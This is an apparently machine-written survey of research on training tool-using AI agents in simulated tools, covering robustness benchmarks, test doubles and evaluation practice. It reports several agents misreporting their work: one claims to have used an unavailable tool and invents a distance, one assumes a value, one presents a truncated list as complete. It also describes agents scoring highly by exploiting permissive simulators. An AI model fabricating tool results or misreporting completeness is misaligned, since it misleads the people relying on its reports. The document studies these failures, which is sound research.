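At a temperature of 0.10, the copy is an extremely permissive double. Its monsters never fire, so the agent survives almost every game whatever it does and has no reason to learn to dodge. In the real game, the agent scored 17 steps lower than random play, a difference that could easily be chance. A developer who saw only the scores in the copy would have chosen this agent over the one that survived more than five times as long in the real game.

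The agent trained at 1.15 also beat the one trained at 1.00, where the copy uses the probabilities exactly as the network learned them. Making the copy harsher than the network's estimate of the game therefore produced a better agent, which fits the earlier calculation that too many simulated failures harm the payment agent less than too few. The best temperature is uncertain, because scores varied widely between games and a second round of training might have produced a different ranking. The collapse at low temperatures is far too large for either to explain.

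Temperature affects whether the monsters shoot, but at higher settings the fireballs also move less predictably and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason. The experiment therefore shows the effect of making a copy more random in general, not the effect of adding one missing kind of failure. The copy also couldn't keep track of how many monsters were in the room, but agents trained in it still learned to survive.

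### Runtime errors after clean training

AgentRobustBench provides the broadest measurements for tool-using agents. Zhou and colleagues took 199 short tasks from five older benchmarks, each with a known correct tool call, and disturbed them in 22 ways, most of them based on bugs people had reported in agent software. They tested 21 models, nearly all with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, on the original tasks and 3,522 disturbed versions.

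| What changes | Example | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wording (4 kinds) | The user's request contains typing errors | Under 5 points |
| Available tools (6 kinds) | A second tool has the same name but the wrong parameters | 10 to 20 points |
| Cost and speed information (6 kinds) | A tool's name suggests that it is cheap, but its description gives a higher cost | About 40 points |
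| Runtime errors (6 kinds) | The first call returns a timeout | About 30 points |

Larger models weren't reliably better. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 lost 38 points to runtime errors and the 8-billion version lost 29.

In the runtime tests, the benchmark answers the model's first call with an error and gives it one more turn. Every test contains an error, so the loss in ordinary use would be smaller. If 1% of calls failed, a task with one call would lose about 0.3 points on average. A task with 50 calls would have at least one error about 40% of the time and lose an average of about 12 points, assuming an error does as much harm there as in the benchmark.

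The most useful comparison is between five versions of one 3-billion-parameter model. The clean training data contained no disturbances. For the varied data, Zhou and colleagues replaced the clean tasks with versions that had disturbed wording, tools or cost information, but no runtime errors. The third column is the accuracy on undisturbed tasks minus the reported loss.

| Version of the model | Undisturbed tasks | After a runtime error | Loss |
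|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 60.8% | 37.1% | 23.7 points |
| Supervised training, clean data | 59.8% | 2.1% | 57.7 points |
| Reinforcement learning, clean data | 63.8% | 32.3% | 31.5 points |
| Reinforcement learning, half varied data | 65.8% | 42.6% | 23.2 points |
| Reinforcement learning, all varied data | 64.3% | 41.2% | 23.1 points |

Supervised training, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, cut accuracy after an error from 37% to 2% when the examples were clean. Reinforcement learning on clean data lowered it by only about five points and raised accuracy on undisturbed tasks by three. In two other models trained the same way, accuracy after an error fell from 36.8% to 32.5% and from 34.4% to 33.2%. Chance could explain any one of the three drops under reinforcement learning, but the gap in accuracy between undisturbed tasks and tasks with errors grew by at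 least seven points in all three models.

With varied data, the loss fell from 31.5 to 23.1 points, a reduction of about 27%, even though the model saw no runtime errors in training. This suggests that agents can learn some recovery without realistic errors. A developer might get part of the benefit from typing errors and duplicate tools, which are much easier to produce than a simulator that fails the way the real service does.

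Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to persistence. In 1,194 tests with runtime errors, the model trained on clean data gave up without a second call 380 times, while the model trained on varied data did so 240 times. Wrong second calls rose only from 428 to 462, so most of the extra attempts were correct.

The 27% improvement looks less impressive when compared with the first row of the table. Before any of this training, runtime errors lowered the model's accuracy by 23.7 points, almost exactly as much as they did after training on varied data. Training on varied data may therefore have mostly avoided damage rather than made the model better at handling errors, though accuracy after an error did end up four points higher than before training.

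The scoring also rewards models for retrying without judging whether a retry makes sense. A model gets full credit for repeating the correct call even after an error message about invalid or expired credentials, although the same call would normally fail again. If the payment agent repeated a charge after every timeout, it would score well on this test but charge some customers twice.

No version of the model was trained on runtime errors, so the study can't show how much more that training would have helped. Zhou and colleagues did make that comparison for misleading cost information. The model trained on clean data got 18.8% of the tasks with misleading cost information right. Training on disturbed wording and tools raised this to 23.0%, and a training set of the same size that included misleading cost information raised it to 30.3%. Practice with the relevant problem therefore accounted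 for a little under two-thirds of the improvement.

These models also never trained against a working double. The training program compared their calls with the correct ones, and no tool replied. The results therefore show what happens when an agent has never had to handle an error, which is a broader condition than training on a permissive simulator.

### Error messages, empty replies and changed rules

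Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a working simulator to study what they call the OpenAgent setting. Their simulator is a Python program with a database of places in Beijing and 12 tools for looking up addresses, telephone numbers, ticket prices and distances. To locate a place from its telephone number, for example, an agent has to look up the place's name and then use the name to get its coordinates.

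Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model by supervised training on correct conversations and by reinforcement learning. The model answered 29% of the 880 test questions correctly before this training, 82% with supervised training and 91% with reinforcement learning. The researchers then changed how the tools behaved. Most rows in the table average three experiments, each of which changed the behavior of a different tool.

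| What the agent faces | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary test | 82% | 91% |
| An error message, when another tool could do the job | 55% | 68% |
| An empty reply, when another tool could do the job | 55% | 63% |
| An error message that names a replacement tool | 57% | 89% |
| An error message that gives a new value for a setting | 58% | 84% |
| A new price rule in the tool's description | 73% | 92% |
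| Tools that now need each other's results in reverse order | 40% | 44% |

These figures include questions that never needed the disturbed tool, so the losses were larger where the change mattered.

The agent trained by reinforcement learning coped well when a message or description specified what to do, but much less well when it had to work out that another tool would help. The supervised agent often carried on after a failed call as if it had succeeded. For example, after a message that the distance tool was unavailable, it reported that it had used the tool and gave a distance of 10,343.2 metres. Lv and colleagues suggest that it learned to ignore replies because every reply in its training conversations had confirmed its plan.

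They also scored how readily an agent changes its approach, from 0 to 1, where 1 means it adapts at once. After a plain error message, the model scored 0.57 before training, 0.37 after reinforcement learning and 0.08 after supervised training. The agent trained by reinforcement learning still answered about three times as many of these questions correctly as the original model, because it was much better at the task overall. But its score for adapting fell from 0.49 at training step 80 to 0.37 at step 280, while its accuracy on the ordinary test, the developer's usual measure, rose from 74% to 91%.

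When no other tool can do the job, the agent should say so. The original model did this in 12.2% of cases, and the supervised agent in 0.2%. The agent trained by reinforcement learning usually noticed the failure but often answered anyway. In one case it acknowledged that the tool was missing and then assumed a distance of "approximately 10000 meters". Its simulator had returned basic error codes during training, but every training question had an answer, and the agent received no reward for admitting that it couldn't find one.

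Lv and colleagues also added disturbed conversations to the supervised training data. The agent refused in 99.2% of the cases where it should when the added conversations contained only fatal errors followed by a refusal, but in only 1.7% when they contained only errors it could correct. Adding these conversations is close to adding one missing outcome to a test double, but they also contained the right response for the model to copy, so the experiment can't separate the effect of encountering the error from the effect of seeing it handled. In reinforcement learning, the agent would have to discover the refusal itself, and the verifier would have to reward it.

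Practice with correctable errors hardly helped agents handle fatal ones, whereas in AgentRobustBench practice with typing errors and duplicate tools helped them handle timeouts. The two results are compatible if mainly persistence carries over from practice, since persistence helps an agent that should try again but not one that should stop.

The simulator's artificial replies might have caused some of these failures, so the researchers replaced the distance tool with the real driving-distance service from the mapping company Amap. They rebuilt the training and test data from its replies and retrained both agents. The supervised agent still ignored instructions to switch tools, both agents still did worse after empty replies, and refusals were still rare.

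Both agents in this check trained on Amap's replies, so it doesn't show how an agent trained on the simulated distance tool would perform with the real one. It does suggest that training on real replies isn't enough by itself to prevent careless habits. Recorded replies seldom include failures, so an agent can learn the same habits from them as from a permissive double.

### Agents that improved on other benchmarks

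Other researchers have trained agents on simulated tools and seen them improve elsewhere. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) replaced the tools entirely with a language model. Their system, Simia, gives the model the tool descriptions, an example conversation and the conversation so far, and the model generates a plausible reply. For example, if the agent asks for a customer's details, the simulator generates an address and a date of birth that fit its earlier replies.

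Li and colleagues used this idea to write practice conversations for supervised training and to answer an agent's tool calls during reinforcement learning. On τ²-Bench, which tests customer service for an airline and a shop, supervised training on the invented conversations raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 36.9% to 58.9%. An 8-billion-parameter model rose from 23.8% to 49.3%, and reinforcement learning in the simulator brought it to 51.0%. When the number of conversations was equal, models trained on the invented ones did about as well on two sets of benchmarks as models trained on conversations from programmed environments, and better on τ²-Bench. However, the simulator had good example conversations to imitate, since they came from data built to resemble τ²-Bench's own domains.

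On OfficeBench, a test of office work across several applications, the simulator even beat the original environment as a place to train. The same 7-billion-parameter model, after the same supervised training, went through reinforcement learning in one or the other:

| Training | Tasks with two applications | Tasks with three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
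| Then reinforcement learning in the original environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Then reinforcement learning in the simulator | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Li and colleagues think the simulator's error messages explain the difference. The original environment returned a short, fixed message when an action failed. The simulator gave reasons, for example that a proposed meeting overlapped with a lunch break, and the agent could use them to correct itself. If so, training on a less faithful double can produce a better agent than training on the original environment.

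However, the advantage over the original environment is small. The reported percentages are consistent with test sets of about 50 tasks each, so the advantage is two or three tasks per set. The simulator also judged whether the agent had succeeded, so its messages may not have been the only cause of the improvement. These messages made failures more informative, whereas a permissive double hides failures, so an agent could benefit from the first kind of inaccuracy and still suffer from the second.

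Surge AI, a company that builds training environments, by contrast aimed for realism. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie et al., 2026) describes the company's simulation of a computer parts shop, with more than 2,500 records and 23 tools. Changes persist, so an agent that processes a return will see it in later searches. Experts wrote the tasks and grading criteria.

Some of the difficulties produce no error message. A search returns at most ten records and gives no warning that there are more. When GPT-5.2 was asked for all of a product's November orders, it received exactly ten, going back only to 18 November, and reported them as the complete list. The payment agent that skips its check makes the same mistake of trusting a reply that looks normal. A simpler double that returned every record at once would give an agent no practice with this problem.

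Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 of these tasks. Its pass rate on 150 other tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, and it also improved on benchmarks from outside the company. Whether such gains would carry over to real services depends partly on what responds to the agent's tool calls during the test.

| Benchmark | Training | Before | After | What answers the agent |
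|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, airline and shop | Simia, 32-billion model | 36.9% | 58.9% | Programmed tools, with GPT-4.1 as the customer |
| OfficeBench | Simia, 7-billion model | 19.2% | 49.6% | The benchmark's own office environment |
| AgentBench, operating system | Simia, 8-billion model | 27.8% | 34.5% | A real Linux system |
| τ²-Bench, shop only | Corecraft | 68.7% | 76.1% | Programmed tools and a simulated customer |
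| BFCL, several calls at once | Corecraft | 91.0% | 95.5% | Nothing; a program checks the calls |
| Toolathlon | Corecraft | 18.8% | 25.6% | Working software, such as Kubernetes |

τ²-Bench is itself a set of doubles. A higher score there shows that the agent learned something useful beyond its own simulator, but both sets of doubles may leave out the same failures. The AgentBench and Toolathlon results are better evidence, because there the agent has to deal with software that its trainers didn't invent.

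The Toolathlon result is especially encouraging because its tasks, which include managing servers and grading coursework, have little to do with computer parts. GLM 4.6 completed 19 of the 108 tasks in all three attempts, up from 10. It also took more turns per task, 33.2 instead of 27.9, and Mehta and colleagues suggest that it used the extra turns to explore more thoroughly and check its work.

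They attribute the gains to the environment's quality, diversity and realism, but they did not compare it with a less realistic version and leave that experiment to future work. Any thousand varied tool tasks might have helped. Simia's gains on τ²-Bench make that possibility worth taking seriously, since its simulator had no database.

### The effect of a single missing failure

The evidence that clean training leaves agents fragile is fairly strong. Two research groups found this fragility with different tasks and models, and in both studies some trained agents handled failures worse than the model they started from. However, the trained agents had only 3 or 7 billion parameters, and far more capable agents might recover better.

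The effect of a single permissive double is much less certain, because these studies changed several things at once. For a cleaner comparison with the payment agent, researchers would train two agents from the same model, with the same tasks and scoring. The card service would always work for one agent, while for the other it would reply "received" and then lose 5% of the charges. The researchers would then test both agents against a service that loses charges, and count how often each one looked up a charge before reporting success. They would need to repeat the training several times, since identical runs can produce different behavior.

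Training a third agent on equally frequent but unrelated failures, such as a misspelled request or a missing product description, would help to settle the disagreement about realistic errors. If it learned to look up charges as often as the agent that had practised with lost charges, a general variety of errors would be enough. The results so far make that doubtful. Persistence carried over from typing errors to timeouts because the agent could see from the timeout message that something had gone wrong, and a lost charge produces no such message.

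## Applying the engineering rules to agent environments

Most of the rules for checking a test double also apply to the simulated tools used to train an agent, but the rules need changes because an agent makes calls that nobody planned and learns from the double's mistakes. Researchers have tested some of these changes, while others are inferences from software practice.

| Rule for software tests | Version for agent training | Evidence |
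|---|---|---|
| Run contract tests on the double and the real service | First restore the data behind each real call, and compare error messages too | Tested for accuracy, but not for its effect on training |
| Replay recorded answers | Add the failures and changes of state that recordings leave out | Developers add some failures; the benefit is inferred |
| Raise an error on unsupported calls | End the attempt and leave it out of training | Partly tested for server faults, inferred for unsupported calls |
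| Make the double faithful enough for the test | Keep adding contract tests based on the agent's logged calls | Inferred |
| Let the service's owner maintain the fake | Publish one shared fake with each service | Inferred |
| Keep a few integration tests | Evaluate on real services kept out of training | Tested for a few tools |

### Restoring the data behind a real call

A contract test is fair only if the double and the real service start from the same data. Suppose the real card service approved a charge because the card had enough credit. If the double declines the same charge because it has no record of the card, the result shows only that the data is missing.

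Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, dealt with this problem when they built simulated versions of personal applications such as Slack and Instagram. The real applications offer tools to agents through MCP servers, programs that follow a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. The researchers built each simulated tool in three steps:

1. People wrote valid calls, and the researchers ran them on the live service with test accounts.
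2. A language model turned these into invalid calls, for example by leaving out a required field or combining arguments that contradict each other. The researchers ran those on the live service too.
3. A language model wrote Python code that reproduced the recorded behaviour, including changes to stored data.

The second step is important because documentation often leaves out the rules for rejecting a call.

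To check the result, Wang and colleagues took 50 real calls to Lark, an office platform with messages and calendars. Half had succeeded and half had failed. For each call, they worked out what data Lark must have held at the time, loaded it into the simulated tool and repeated the call. They did the same with tools that a model had written from the documentation alone.

| | From documentation | From recorded calls |
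|---|---|---|
| Successful calls that also succeeded in the double | 12 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Failed calls that also failed in the double | 17 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Overall agreement | 58% | 94% |
| Similarity of the replies' wording (METEOR, from 0 to 1) | 0.32 | 0.87 |

The documentation-only tools accepted 8 calls that Lark had rejected and refused 13 that it had accepted. They also returned generic error messages instead of Lark's specific codes. A unit test may check only that an error occurred, but an agent reads the message to decide what to do next, so for an agent the wording of errors is part of the contract. Lv and colleagues' agents, for example, recovered far more often when the message named a replacement tool.

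The sample is small, so one wrongly accepted call out of 25 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 20%. If each valid call had an independent 8% chance of getting a wrong reply, a task with ten valid calls would have a 57% chance of at least one wrong reply. Because Wang and colleagues built their tools to evaluate agents, the comparison doesn't show that training with more accurate tools produces better agents.

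*ClawsBench* (2026) describes a similar check for simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and three other services. The check compares field names, value types and changes to stored data with recordings from real accounts. Comparing types would not catch an amount given in dollars instead of cents.

### Tests that never reach the real server

In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis*, Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started from the source code of more than 1,000 real MCP servers. A language model rewrote each tool as a Python function that needed no account or network connection, and wrote unit tests for it. The pipeline accepted a function once it passed its tests. If a function failed, the model could simplify its internal logic as long as the inputs and outputs kept their original format. The pipeline discarded tools that still failed after a set number of attempts.

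Source code is a better starting point than documentation because it contains the rules the server applies. But the unit tests never run against the server, so the function and its tests can share the model's mistakes.

A model that is allowed to simplify the doubles could also make them accept requests that the original servers would reject. Suppose the original server rejects a second charge with the same order number, and the model's version of that rule keeps failing its test. The model could drop the rule, and the double would still return "approved" in the right format. Running a sample of the generated tests against the original servers would reveal this, but it would bring back some of the set-up work that the pipeline avoids.

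The pipeline produces more tools that change data. Shi and colleagues found that tools that only read information made up more than 75% of the tools in three earlier datasets. Real tools that change data usually require an account, so they are harder to collect. An agent trained mostly on read-only tools gets little practice with the consequences of its own actions.

Fang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, also turned tools into code, starting from a collection of more than 30,000 tools. They inspected some of the results by hand and found them highly consistent with the official code of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. Because τ-bench is also simulated, their check compared one test double with another.

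### What 241,949 recorded answers leave out

In *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate tools, using 241,949 request-response pairs. Their simulator first applies fixed rules that reject calls with missing or badly formed arguments and sometimes inject an error such as a network failure. If the call passes, the simulator looks for a stored answer, and the model writes a reply only if none exists.

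The researchers describe the pairs as real, but 10,000 of them (4%) came from Simia, where a language model invented the replies. The pairs cover at most about 12,000 tools, while the simulator's library has 50,011, so the model has only a description to work from for most tools. Cleaning removed two-thirds of the 747,226 pairs originally collected, which was probably necessary but may have made the tools look tidier than they are.

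A request and its response also don't show the data behind them. The same request for a card's balance might return 1,000 before a charge and 500 after it, but a simulator that looked up stored answers by the request alone would still report 1,000 after the charge. A single request and response also can't show that a charge was lost after the service replied "received". Injected network failures don't reproduce this problem, because the agent can see them. A developer would have to add lost charges deliberately and let the agent discover them by looking up the payment.

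Yue and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter agent completed more tasks on the ToolBench benchmark than agents based on GPT-4.1. They didn't train a second agent in a less accurate simulator, so the result doesn't show how much the recorded answers contributed.

### Code or a language model?

A simulator written as code keeps a card's balance in a variable and subtracts each charge, but a language model acting as the simulator has to work out the balance from earlier messages. For example, the simulator in *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) receives each new request along with the history of previous calls and replies. Working out the current state becomes harder as changes accumulate. *EnvSimBench* (2026) cites earlier work in which models predicted a program's behaviour less accurately as the number of linked updates grew.

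Language models have the advantage in coverage. In *GTM*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on invented calls to more than 20,000 tools, and it can imitate a new tool from a description. Its replies met all the quality criteria in 95.5% of single-call tests but only 86.7% of tests with several turns. A larger language model judged the replies, so these figures measure how plausible they are more than how well they match a real service. The four kinds of error the model learned are all caller mistakes, such as a missing argument, and don't include timeouts or lost requests.

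Ren and colleagues then trained agents with the simulator and with real tools.

| Tool | Agent trained with the real tool | Agent trained with GTM | Training time, real tool and GTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, similar to tools GTM had learned | Score of 0.424 | Score of 0.417 | 9.2 hours and 1.5 hours |
| Document retrieval, unlike any tool GTM had learned | About 0.4 | 0.34 at step 40, then a collapse | Not comparable |
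| Checker for graphics-chip code, after extra training of GTM | 8% of programs matched the standard speed | 5% | 16.9 hours and 1.5 hours |

The search result is encouraging because the agents used the real search tool in the final test. However, the simulator based its search results on the correct answer to each training question, and a simulated card service has no such answer to use. For document retrieval, 30 steps with the simulator followed by 70 with the real tool worked as well as using the real tool throughout, but saved little time.

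Simulators written as code take work to build, but they aren't necessarily slow to use. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in 30 hours with a language model simulating the tools, compared with 170 hours for a method that uses code. They attribute the longer time to that method's complex environments, so the difference may come from harder tasks rather than from the use of code. One sensible but untested approach is to use code for balances, permissions and records, and a language model for free text such as emails.

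### Calls that the double doesn't support

Google's rule that a fake should raise an error on any unsupported call assumes that a programmer will read the error, but in training the agent reads it.

Suppose a customer returns one of two items. The real card service can refund part of a payment, but the double can't. The agent can request a partial refund, or it can cancel the whole payment and charge the card again, which is clumsier. In a group of eight attempts, the agent requests the partial refund in three and gets the double's error each time. It cancels and recharges in the other five, and four of those succeed.

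If the verifier scores the three refund attempts as failures, the group's mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and GRPO gives each refund attempt an advantage of −1. The agent learns to avoid a legitimate action because the developer hadn't yet written it into the double. The environment should instead end those attempts, mark them invalid and remove them before it calculates the advantages. The other five then have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4:

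```
successful recharge:  (1 − 0.8) / 0.4 = +0.5
failed recharge:      (0 − 0.8) / 0.4 = −2

sum of the five:      4 × 0.5 − 2 = 0
```

Because the advantages add up to zero, training rewards recharging correctly without favouring recharging over refunding. If the developer instead calculates the advantages from all eight attempts and then removes the three, the remaining five advantages add up to 4 × 1 − 1 = 3, and training still pushes the agent away from refunds.

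Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, used this order for server faults in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications. If the server crashed through no fault of the agent, they removed the attempt before scoring. If the agent caused the crash, for example by writing an endless loop, they counted the attempt as a failure. Similar training runs levelled off at about 47% of tasks completed before they added this fault handling, and reached 73–74% afterwards. The gain can't be credited to the removal alone, because the same work made the server more stable and the researchers didn't record how many attempts they removed. This evidence concerns crashes, so applying the rule to missing features is an inference.

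The developer should define invalid attempts narrowly. If the real service would also reject a call, the agent should see the real error and receive an ordinary score, or it won't learn from its mistakes. Removing attempts also has drawbacks, because an agent that was already failing avoids a low score, and no agent gets to practise partial refunds. The developer should therefore count invalid attempts by type and add the missing features that cause the most of them.

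Recorded answers raise the same problem. *Firefly* (2026) describes a simulator in which 78.9% of replies are exact copies of real replies. If a call differs in meaning from every similar recording, the agent gets a tool error. The recordings needed for the expected solution are always available, but an agent that tries another sensible route may learn that the route doesn't work.

Occasional false errors may do little harm if they occur at random. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter agent tolerated a low rate of random "not available" messages during training, though a high rate clearly hurt it. A missing feature is different because the same action fails every time.

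The scoring method can make this worse. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) proposes rewarding agents for the share of their tool calls that run without error. An unsupported refund call would then count against the agent even if the agent recovered and finished the task. Yue and colleagues' scoring gives −0.5 to an honest report that the tools failed, the same score it gives to an answer invented without enough evidence. The attempt should be invalid if a gap in the simulator caused the failure, but the honest report deserves credit if the developer injected the failure on purpose.

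### When "faithful enough for the test" stops working

Trenk and Bly require a fake to match the real service "only from the perspective of the test". This works because the programmer who writes a test knows which calls it will make. Tang and colleagues make a similar argument for agents. They suggest that a simulated weather service can report the wrong weather for Seattle, as long as the agent learns to choose the right tool, give it the right city and date, and read the reply.

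That is reasonable for the temperature in Seattle, but it is risky for rules about which calls a service accepts, because the agent's calls change during training. Zhou and colleagues found that after a tool error, wrong second calls typically repeated the same tool with slightly different arguments. A double is most likely to respond incorrectly to these slightly changed calls because nobody planned for them.

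A developer can't list these calls in advance, but the environment can log them. Periodically during training, the developer could select new or increasingly common calls, restore the data they depend on, and send them to the service's sandbox, a test version that affects no real customers. Any difference between the sandbox's response and the environment's would become a new contract test. In the earlier example, the agent left out the order number in 1% of attempts before training and 99% afterwards. A sample of 100 early attempts would have a 37% chance of missing the problem, while a handful of late ones would almost certainly include it.

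The logs of successful attempts need the most attention, because an agent that exploits a permissive double gets high scores. *SEAL* (2026) describes the nearest method researchers have tried, a training loop that instead uses failures in the agent's logs to add hints to what the agent sees in the next round. The loop doesn't change how the tools behave, so it wouldn't correct a double that accepts too much.

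Google's rule that a service's owner should maintain its fake is harder to apply to agent environments, because the tools in a 50,011-tool simulator have thousands of owners, who may not know the simulator exists. A company that publishes an MCP server could publish a fake with it, which would benefit every developer who trains agents on that service. Updating the fake would not change agents already trained on an old version, so developers would need to record which version each agent used.

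### Evaluation on services kept out of training

An agent also needs the equivalent of an integration test, which means evaluating it on a real service or a sandbox that was not used in its training. For example, when Ren and colleagues tested with the real retrieval tool, they found that training only on the simulator eventually led to collapse.

Yue and colleagues used their simulator only for training and left ToolBench's test tasks out of it, but 44% of the simulator's pairs came from ToolBench. The test tasks were therefore new but drew on a familiar catalogue of tools. Holding out whole services as well would be a stricter test of whether an agent can handle tools that its simulator never imitated.

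Real services are usually too slow for training but fast enough for evaluation. Pu and colleagues' agent made 2,880 attempts per training step, averaging 42.5 turns each. Ren and colleagues faced a service limit of 40 requests a minute. If each turn sent one request under that limit, a single step would take 51 hours and all 90 steps would take more than six months. One evaluation on 168 tasks would take about three hours.

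Live services have drawbacks besides being slow. *ClawsBench* points out that agents can make irreversible mistakes on them and that the results are hard to reproduce. Test accounts limit the damage, but somebody has to create them, reset their data and keep them working. Graves warns that large tests can become "resource sinks" even in ordinary software.

Rare failures also take many payments to find this way. If a service loses 1% of charges, an evaluation needs about 300 payments for a 95% chance of including at least one lost charge. A quicker approach, again inferred from software testing, is to put a small program between the agent and the sandbox. It would pass most calls through unchanged, but sometimes reply "received" and discard the charge. The agent would then face both real replies and a failure the developer chose in the same test.

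Developers also have to limit how often they use the evaluation. If they run it after every change and keep whichever agent scores best, they gradually fit the agent to the services it is tested on, so they should keep at least one service unused until the final test.
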